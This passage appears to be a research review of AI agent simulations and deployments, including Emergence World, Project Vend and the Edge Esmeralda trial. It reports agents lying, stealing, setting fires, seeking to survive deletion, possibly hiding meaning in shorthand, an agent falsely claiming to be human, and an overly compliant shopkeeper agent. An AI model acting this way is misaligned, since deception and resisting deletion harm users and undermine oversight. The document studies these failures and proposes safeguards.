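Outside Claude's town, the check confirmed only 21 of 52 flags, or 40%. Some of the false alarms were about true statements. When a Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and set a fire, the judge flagged the complaint as a fabrication, though the logs record Anvil doing both. The judge was given only the other actions in the same batch, with at most 300 characters of detail about each, so it often lacked the information to check what had happened.

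The judge also counted offers as completed acts. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all the towns Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes. In one of the two trades, the recipient returned the money.

The judge's totals for all kinds of misconduct were far too high as well, because it counted failed attempts and later mentions of an offence. It counted 1,018 violations in Gemini's town, where the agents committed 683 offences, and 414 in Grok's, where they committed 183. It also counted more violations in Claude's town (29) than in GPT-5-mini's (23).

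Even a check against the records can give the wrong result. Akkil and colleagues list one statement from the mixed town as confirmed misinformation. It was about an agent called Lux, who didn't exist. But the residents had voted to create Lux, and the town hall had marked the proposal as implemented, so the speaker may have believed the official record.

The check also covers only what the judge flagged, so nobody knows how many lies the judge missed. A researcher could look for them without a judge by finding every message in which an agent states its balance and comparing the stated balance with the ledger. This would be more efficient than reading a random sample of the remaining actions. If a researcher read 300 of them and found no lies, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 700 lies.

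Many studies of simulated people rely on such judges, including those that scored agents' emotional continuity in Sentipolis and their values in the World Values Survey simulation. Those judges may have lower error rates because they could read the text they had to score, while a judge of lies needs facts from outside the text. But Emergence World shows that error rates can differ between the groups being compared. Claude's town had 29 flags, of which 18 were confirmed as lies, while the mixed town had 28, of which 12 were confirmed. Researchers should therefore check a sample from each group before comparing them.

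### Whether agents change with their company

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's safety depends partly on its neighbours. As evidence, they compare the share of a model's actions that were offences when it was the only model in a town and when other models were present.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Rate alone | Rate in the mixed town | Offences in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
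| Gemini | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 2 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The most striking change was in the three Grok agents, which committed 10 offences in 2,277 actions. At the rate in Grok's own town, they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents' mostly law-abiding neighbours restrained them.

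The agents' roles could also explain the drop. The rate for Grok's own town covers all ten characters, including Anchor, who is supposed to create conflict, and Flora, who may "destabilize rivals". Both were among the first to commit offences there. In the mixed town, Gemini powered Anchor and Flora, while Grok powered a scientist, a designer of tools and an intelligence specialist. A fairer comparison would use only those three characters in both towns.

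Gemini's average rate differed by 1.1 points between the two towns, which is small compared with the differences between agents. In the mixed town, Flora's rate was 7.8%, Mira's was 3.1% and Anchor's was 0.6%. Flora and Mira committed 216 of that town's 237 offences. With so few agents, a change in one agent's behaviour can move the model's average by more than 1.1 points.

The result for Claude comes from a single episode. Over the first ten days, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade, one of the two Claude agents, then threatened her and stole from her twice. The threat and the thefts were the only offences in the Claude agents' 8,168 actions, and the threat shouldn't count, because the paper's list of offences includes only punches, thefts and arson. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived in the same town and committed no offences.

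In Claude's own town, Kade took 1,826 actions without an offence. If Kade had been as likely to offend there as in the mixed town, the chance of seeing no offences would still have been about 26%. The bigger problem with comparing the towns is that nobody in Claude's town burned Kade's home, so Kade may have been equally ready to retaliate in both but had a reason to in only one. A single act of revenge can't confirm the suggestion in Akkil and colleagues' blog post that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

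Deaths also affect the comparison, because an agent that dies early contributes only its early behaviour. Seven of the ten agents in the mixed town died, and the rate for the Grok-only town covers just four days. The deaths may explain why offences in the mixed town levelled off around 8 April. The blog post gives that date for the seven deaths, which left fewer agents to commit offences. The paper instead attributes the levelling off to saturation or growing restraint.

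To test whether neighbours influence an agent, researchers could run many copies of Claude's town and have a script burn Kade's home twice in half of them. If Kade retaliated in those towns too, the provocation would be enough to explain the thefts. Researchers could also place Kade among violent neighbours who leave Kade alone. If Kade started stealing anyway, that would be much better evidence that agents pick up their neighbours' norms.

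### One reported run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published results from only one run. They report that the overall outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied, and they don't say by how much. Readers therefore can't tell whether Gemini's 683 offences were typical, or whether the mixed town usually ended with three survivors. Akkil and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

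They also chose cheaper versions of the models to save money. The Grok agents ran on a version without the reasoning step that many newer models use before they answer. The results therefore don't show what the companies' best models would have done.

The agents had access to real weather, news and the internet. All the towns received the same weather and news, but agents could run their own searches. A team repeating the test couldn't give its agents the internet as it was in April 2026. The platform can turn these sources off, which would make a repeat much easier to compare.

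Sources differ on the number of offences in the mixed town. The blog post gives 352, and heise's *Research simulation* reports over 350. The paper's table of individual agents adds up to 237, while the judge's raw count was 600. Akkil and colleagues don't explain the gap between 352 and 237. The number of fires also varies. The table lists 28 by Flora, but the account of her feud with Kade gives 56. The town was violent by any of these counts, but the comparison of rates between towns depends on which count is right.

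The paper's daily totals cover 29 March to 14 April. These dates are consistent with a town clock running at normal speed, although there are 17 of them for a 15-day run.

The evidence conflicts on whether Grok's town declined suddenly. The blog post argues that agent societies tip abruptly into dysfunction rather than declining gradually, and alphai.cz (2026) sees this in the company's chart of the town, describing two quiet days and then a jump in crime on the third. But the judge flagged 51 violations on the first date and between 71 and 100 on each of the next four. These figures look more like steady violence than a tipping point, though they aren't conclusive because the judge overcounts.

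Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It sells agent systems, and in its blog post it calls for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software mathematically proven to meet its specification. According to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), Nitta founded the company to build trustworthy autonomous AI. Outside checks are more important because of this interest, though it doesn't make the data wrong. The paper announces the release of the logs, but before the second season the project's GitHub page listed the record of tool calls as "coming soon" (Akkil and colleagues).

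### The second season

In September 2026, Emergence AI announced the results of Emergence World 2, which ran for 16 days with newer models. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists eight towns. Seven ran on one model each, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and the eighth used a mix of models. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) gives the number of towns as seven.

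Grok's town died on the fourth day again. The agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate, according to the Bulgarian news article *Нова притеснителна симулация*. This run used a newer Grok model, so the first early death is less likely to have been bad luck, though both results came from the same company and a similar environment. Every other town lasted more than two weeks, including the one on GPT-5.5, so we can't assume that the failure of GPT-5-mini's town is typical of OpenAI's models.

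This time the researchers also staged emergencies, such as a false report that lawmakers were about to shut the towns down. Barkley reports that agents accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, and looked for ways to survive deletion. Staging emergencies is more informative than waiting for problems to arise, because every town faces the same events.

The agents' messages became hard to understand, and this finding drew the most attention. The researchers couldn't understand as many as about 55% of messages in Gemini's town and 50% in GPT's, but they could understand nearly all of them in the Qwen and Mistral towns. In GPT's town, for example, agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean a confirmed absence of a signal.

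Nitta told reporters that there was clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent, but the message counts alone don't show that. People who work together for weeks also develop shorthand, without meaning to hide anything. Some phrases may also have meant little to the agents. Researchers could give a message to an agent from the same town and to a newcomer, and compare their responses. If the resident acts on it correctly and the newcomer can't, the message has a shared meaning. To show concealment, researchers would also need evidence that agents write more plainly when they think nobody is watching.

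No independent team appears to have repeated either season.

### Instructions and software limits

Akkil and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't rely on instructions to keep agents safe. They expect some models to stop following an instruction such as "don't steal" after weeks of pressure. They also cite a mathematical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, a prompt of limited length can make it do so. They therefore want the surrounding software to block dangerous actions.

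Emergence World's program already enforces limits on some tools. When an agent tries to vote, the program checks whether the agent is at the town hall. If not, the vote fails, whatever the agent believes or claims. A stricter system could require a signed permission before an agent spends money or deletes another agent. Akkil and colleagues would combine these limits with safety training, oversight by the agents themselves and outside monitoring.

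The towns support the first half of the argument. Agents committed offences in four of five towns despite having read that these acts were crimes. But the prompt also rewarded punching with Influence, so the study doesn't show how well a clear instruction would have worked. Even with these mixed instructions, the agents in Claude's town committed no offences throughout the run. The mathematical result also concerns someone deliberately searching for a harmful prompt rather than a model gradually losing its restraint.

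The study offers less evidence for the second half, because no town had software that blocked punching or theft. Such software would have prevented those acts, but the study can't show whether the agents would have found other ways to harm one another or whether the limits would have interfered with useful work.

A software limit also enforces only the condition its designer chose. The theft tool already required the thief to be near the victim, and it allowed every theft that met this condition. Lies are harder to block because agents tell them with the same tools they use for ordinary conversation. The software could still make some lies useless, for example by attaching an agent's real balance to every request for credits.

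A direct test would compare three versions of the town, each run several times. The first would keep the existing prompt. The second would plainly ban violence and theft and remove the reward for punching. The third would keep the existing prompt but block both acts in software. If the second version had almost no offences, clear instructions would be enough for that model over that period. If agents in the third version lied or set fires more often than in the first, the software blocks would have shifted some of the harm instead of preventing it.

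## Letting people and agents work together

If Marta promises another agent 20 rails and never delivers them, the researcher learns something and nobody is worse off, but breaking the same promise to Ines, an invented human player who has kept her evening free to finish the line, wastes Ines's evening. Including people also creates problems that a village of agents doesn't have. Ines might grow fond of Marta, mistake her for a human player, or leave so many decisions to her that nobody can tell later who made them.

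The best experiments on these risks compared large groups of people but lasted only 40 minutes. The deployments that lasted weeks had no comparison group, and the organisations that ran them wrote most of the accounts.

### What a person gains from an agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or a GPT-4o agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace with a chat window. The agent could send messages, write text and choose or generate images, as a human partner could, but it couldn't submit an ad. Other people then rated the ads.

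| Measure | A person with an agent, compared with two people |
|---|---|
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Text quality (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.32 points higher |
| Image quality (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.14 points lower |
| Variety of the texts | Lower |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 9 percentage points higher |
| Share of social or emotional messages | 11 percentage points lower |
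| Share of the text that the partner wrote | 58%, compared with 50% |

Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where those from both kinds of team performed about equally well. Better text brought slightly more clicks, but not enough to make one group's ads clearly outperform the other's.

The 50% figure is for ads per person, not per team. Based on the totals, a person with an agent made about 5.8 ads, while a pair of people made about 7.6. Replacing a human colleague with an agent therefore cut the team's output by about a quarter but freed one person for other work.

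Part of the gain may also come from the rules, because both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad, while a person with an agent could submit one alone. The experiment included nobody working without a partner, so it can't show whether the agent helped or the human colleague slowed things down. On the other hand, Ju and Aral left out the 14% of human pairs in which one partner dropped out. An employer would count those pairs as failures, which would make the agents look better.

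People talked differently to an agent than to a human partner from the start. They gave the agent instructions and edited less by hand, whereas human pairs apologised for getting coffee and discussed whether blue was better than green. In human pairs, people who talked more about social matters also produced more ads. With an agent, that link disappeared, and people who kept to the task made better ads. These are correlations, so they don't show that a chatty person would make better ads by keeping to the task with an agent.

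### Promises without actions

An agent's empty promise is more harmful than a refusal, because a person who hears "I'll bring the rails" stops looking for rails. Agents can easily make such promises when the part that generates speech has no information about what the part that controls actions will do.

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's own models. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked the fridge. Staff ordered through the office chat, and Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and kept notes outside its context window.

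When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Customers couldn't tell these statements from reliable ones because Claudius wrote both in the same confident style.

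In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the most useful fix was a procedure in which the harness prompted Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but customers were more likely to get what it had quoted.

This is evidence that the problem occurs in real work, but nobody has counted how often Claudius failed to do what it said it would, so we don't know how common the problem is. An experiment like Ju and Aral's could measure the rate, because their software logged every message and edit. A researcher could search the messages for offers such as "I'll rewrite the headline" and check whether a new headline followed within two minutes.

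### A partner that gives in

Smallville's Isabella accepted nearly every suggestion for her party. Claudius was also easily persuaded, and staff got it to issue discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too quick to agree.

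Better models and tools improved the trading. In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer versions of Claude, could always see what it had paid for an item, and rarely lost money over a week. Claudius was still easy to fool. During a vote on a name for a new manager agent, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted the claim. After a further suggestion, it announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

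Anthropic changed the model, the prompts and the tools over the same months, so it is hard to say which change helped most. Some of the improvement may also have come from the customers, who had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. When Anthropic invited reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* to try, they found new ways to get things for free.

Giving the agent a different personality might make it less compliant. A relevant second analysis of the ad experiment, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), covers the 1,258 people who had worked with an agent and the 7,266 ads they made. Because it uses the same people as the first analysis, it isn't independent confirmation.

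The researchers had instructed each agent, at random, to be high or low in each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used a ten-question survey to measure the same traits in the people. The ads were notably poor for three combinations of traits.

| Person | Agent | Effect on ad quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
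| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

In all three combinations, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent low in the same trait. Ju and Aral suggest this compliance may have lowered the quality. If so, an agreeable agent can be a poor partner even if it is pleasant to work with.

The effects are smaller than they look in the table. In Ju and Aral's model, each figure compares people at opposite ends of a trait's scale. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, −0.39 becomes about −0.10. The instructions also barely changed how the agents wrote. High and low versions of a trait differed by at most 0.17 standard deviations. No combination had a clear effect on how people rated the teamwork.

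The results don't give a designer a simple rule, either. Pairing similar personalities worked in some cases and pairing different ones in others, and Ju and Aral say they couldn't have fully predicted which. They also used only one model, from 2024, for one task. The sensible way to use their study in Marta's village is to copy its method, randomly giving players different versions of Marta and seeing which version they build more track with.

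### Claiming to be a person

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but the company employed no one by that name. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking supplier and claimed that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

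Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send several emails to the company's security team. Its notes describe a meeting where security told it that, as an April Fool's joke, somebody had modified it to believe it was human. That meeting hadn't happened either, but Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after passing on the explanation.

Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. The prompt may have contributed, because it gave Claudius a name and a "home office" and described it as the owner of a vending machine, though it also called it a digital agent. Claudius had been told some false things, such as that it was using email when its messages went through the office chat. One episode in one run can't show how often such things happen.

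This risk is greater for simulated people than for a shopkeeper, because they are given human personas. If Ines asks Marta whether she is a real person, Marta has to lie to stay in character. In UK tests in the summer of 2026, agents used false identities with a real person.

People are fairly good at spotting an agent, at least when they suspect one. Ju and Aral didn't reveal whether the partner was a human or an agent until after the task. In the survey that followed, 94.5% of people with an agent partner identified it correctly, compared with 57.4% of those with a human partner. Ju and Aral counted undecided people, who chose the middle of the scale, as believing that the partner was an AI, which raised the first figure and lowered the second. Even so, many people with a human partner weren't confident that the partner was human. In a village with undisclosed agents, Ines may therefore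 start to distrust the other human players too.

A label on the agent wouldn't have prevented the blazer episode, since every customer already knew that Claudius was a program. Even when people know they are dealing with an agent, somebody still has to check what it tells them about itself.

### When one agent checks another

A designer might add a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half.

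But Cash turned down just over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management.

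Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, so they tended to miss the same things. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents welcomed it, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds. A human colleague then mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. An agent running on a different model might have caught the problem, though the experiment didn't test one.

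A third agent, which designed T-shirts and stress balls, was more useful. It had its own job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. When work is divided this way, agents depend less often on what others tell them, which is also where the teams in MineCollab ran into trouble.

The ads in Ju and Aral's study show a milder form of the problem. The more text people left to the agent, the better the text was on average, and the more it resembled everyone else's. If the model has a recurring fault, such as putting an exaggerated claim in headlines, that fault will turn up in the work of many people who never spoke to one another. This is an inference from the similarity the study measured.

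Project Vend's customers were mostly people who understood language models and enjoyed tricking them. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened an ordinary shop in San Francisco with an agent in charge, which should provide evidence about other kinds of customers.

### An agent for every resident

Claudius served a whole office, whereas in June 2026 each resident of Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Northern California, could have their own agent. Earlier projects had also run agents outside simulations for long periods. In AI Village, run by AI Digest, 11 agents worked towards fundraising and subscriber goals. Edge Esmeralda (2026), a plan published before the trial, argued that such projects lacked agents tied to particular people who had to live together and put up with the results.

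According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, 239 agents took part over four weeks. Residents reached their agents through a messaging app. Each agent could search the village calendar, sign its owner up for a talk, and negotiate with other agents about whether their owners should meet.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wishes that residents had shared with their agents | 505 |
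| Possible connections found | 9,688 |
| Introductions offered to residents | 572 |
| Introductions that both people accepted | 147 |

"Accepted" means the two people began to chat. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes the 147 as meetings in person, which the organisers don't claim. Some people did meet. One organiser overheard a resident tell another that an agent had suggested they talk, and two others found they shared an obscure hobby.

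The organisers' account doesn't show whether the agents increased the number of friendships. The organisers had predicted that residents with active agents would make more new acquaintances than residents with idle ones, but the account doesn't report that comparison. It also leaves for next time the question of whether the introductions led to anything useful. People who come to a month-long village to meet others would have met many without the agents.

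The trial is better evidence about what goes wrong. One early tester praised the setup, then noticed that the agent's summary of them included things they had never told it. Agents also credited their owners with ideas the owners hadn't had. An invented detail can spread to other agents, because an agent uses its information about its owner when it negotiates with them. Cosmos Institute doesn't say how many residents these errors affected or whether any false detail reached a stranger.

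Huxiu also reports that on 13 June two apparently different agents replied one after the other in the residents' online forum, and that records showed both posts came from the same account. No other report on the trial seems to mention this. It could have been a person running two agents or one agent posting under two names, and in either case forum readers would have mistaken one participant for two.

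Some of the trouble came from agents doing their jobs. They used up a shared supply of credits for calls to the language models. They also suggested more people to meet than anyone had time for. After one talk, four or five people wrote to the same resident to arrange a meeting. Testing any single agent would not have revealed either problem, because each request was reasonable.

### Who made the decision

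Residents saw very little of what their agents did. Over the four weeks, they sent 4,866 recorded messages, about 20 per agent, while the agents processed 17.5 billion tokens, or roughly 3.6 million for each resident message. Much of that was probably text that the software resent with every call.

People made the final decision on introductions. The agents' successful negotiations typically took 4.9 seconds, and it then took about 20 hours for both owners to agree. That delay reflects people making a real decision. About twenty residents also wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate, without being asked.

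In the village fund, residents created 82 characters, called Sims, each with a set of principles and a way of speaking, to judge 35 proposals on their behalf. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim estimated how much value a proposal would gain from more money, and a program combined the estimates to award $1,000. The $10,000 went to projects including filament for 3D printers, a sauna and a hat made from old fishing nets. The residents had helped to write their Sims' principles, but Cosmos Institute says they didn't confirm the final allocation before it was recorded.

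One owner said their Sim had voted much as they would have. Another liked hers but corrected one of its votes. Two comments don't establish how well 82 Sims represented their owners, and there is reason for doubt, since even the long interviews by Park, Zou and colleagues didn't help a model predict what people would do with real money. The organisers could easily have tested the Sims by asking the owners to vote on a few proposals before seeing the results.

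Cosmos Institute also argues that people lose something when agents vote for them, because people revise their own views by reading proposals and hearing objections. Nobody measured this in the trial, but Ju and Aral measured a smaller shift of the same kind. In the roughly three minutes after a person praised the agent's work, the agent's share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points. Praise for a human partner had no clear effect. So people hand over more work once an agent has pleased them, and they can do this without deciding how much it should do.

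### Attachment and other concerns

Attachment is the risk with the least evidence here. A character that remembers a person's troubles, is always available and never loses patience could easily matter to that person. When Park and colleagues presented Smallville, they warned that people can become attached to a program even when they know what it is. They proposed that agents should say they are programs and shouldn't, for example, return a declaration of love.

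This argument couldn't be tested in Smallville, because nobody lived with its characters. Ju and Aral didn't measure well-being, and a 40-minute session would have been too short to do so. A resident of Edge Esmeralda wrote that she "kinda" loved her snarky Sim, but she may have meant it only in the way people say they love a possession.

A researcher could measure attachment by asking players every week how they would feel if Marta were gone, and by giving some of them a version of the agent with the same skills but no character. The answers would also help in planning the end of the run. Players who will spend a month with Marta should be told the closing date before they start.

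Park and colleagues raise other concerns, again without measuring them. An agent that misjudges what a person wants could annoy or harm them. Somebody could use convincing characters to tailor persuasion or spread false information, so the operator should keep logs to detect such misuse. Designers might also consult simulated people instead of asking the people concerned, which Park and colleagues say they should never do.

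### Before people join

These cases suggest that a researcher who wants to let Ines and other players into Marta's village should start with a few testers in a copy of the village, where nothing they break matters. The testers would try to trick the agents, as Anthropic's staff did.

Every player should learn before the first conversation which characters are agents, and the label should stay visible in the game. Marta can keep her history as a ferry pilot, but her prompt should instruct her to answer truthfully if anybody sincerely asks whether she is human. In the EU, under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. China's rules on human-like AI services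 took effect in July 2026.

The harness should keep a list of what each agent has promised and compare it with the game's own records.

| Marta's promise to Ines | What the harness checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rails by Friday at six | Items that passed from Marta to Ines | 8 rails |
| To meet at the harbour at noon | Marta's position at noon | Kept |
| To leave the oak by the shed standing | Blocks that Marta has removed | Broken on Tuesday |

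Finding promises in ordinary conversation takes another language model, which will miss some and invent others. A more reliable design gives Marta a tool for recording a promise and shows Ines a mark when Marta uses it, so Ines knows that an offer without the mark may be only talk. Ines should also see which promises Marta kept, because a player who knows that Marta keeps six out of ten can plan accordingly.

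The software should limit what an agent can do, whatever anyone persuades it to attempt. Even in the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius couldn't make purchases without a human. Each agent also needs its own allowance of shared resources, so that one busy agent can't use up everybody's credits, as happened in California. For decisions that bind other people, such as spending a common fund, the owner should confirm the agent's choice before it takes effect.

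One named person should be able to stop the run, and the players should know who it is and how to reach them at any hour, in case an agent starts emailing security in the middle of the night. That person needs a switch that halts all the agents at once and saves their state, so that the researchers can find out what went wrong. The person should practise using the switch before any players join. It also helps to agree in advance on events that will stop the run automatically, such as an agent insisting to a player that it is human.

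Finally, players have to consent to what the agents will remember about them. In California, the organisers encouraged residents to ask their usual chatbot to write down what it knew about them. Residents could then remove whatever they didn't want to share and give the rest to their village agent. Ines should likewise be able to read, correct or delete Marta's entries about her.

Deleting an entry also means deleting what came from it. If Ines tells Marta about her divorce, Marta may store a reflection that Ines is lonely, plan to visit her more often, and mention the divorce to Tomas, who stores it too. The harness could find the reflection through the pointers that Smallville keeps from each reflection to its evidence. To find Tomas's copy, it would need a similar pointer from what he heard to the conversation where he heard it, which the researcher has to build in before the run starts.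 Players should also know whether copies will remain in saved prompts and backups, and for how long.
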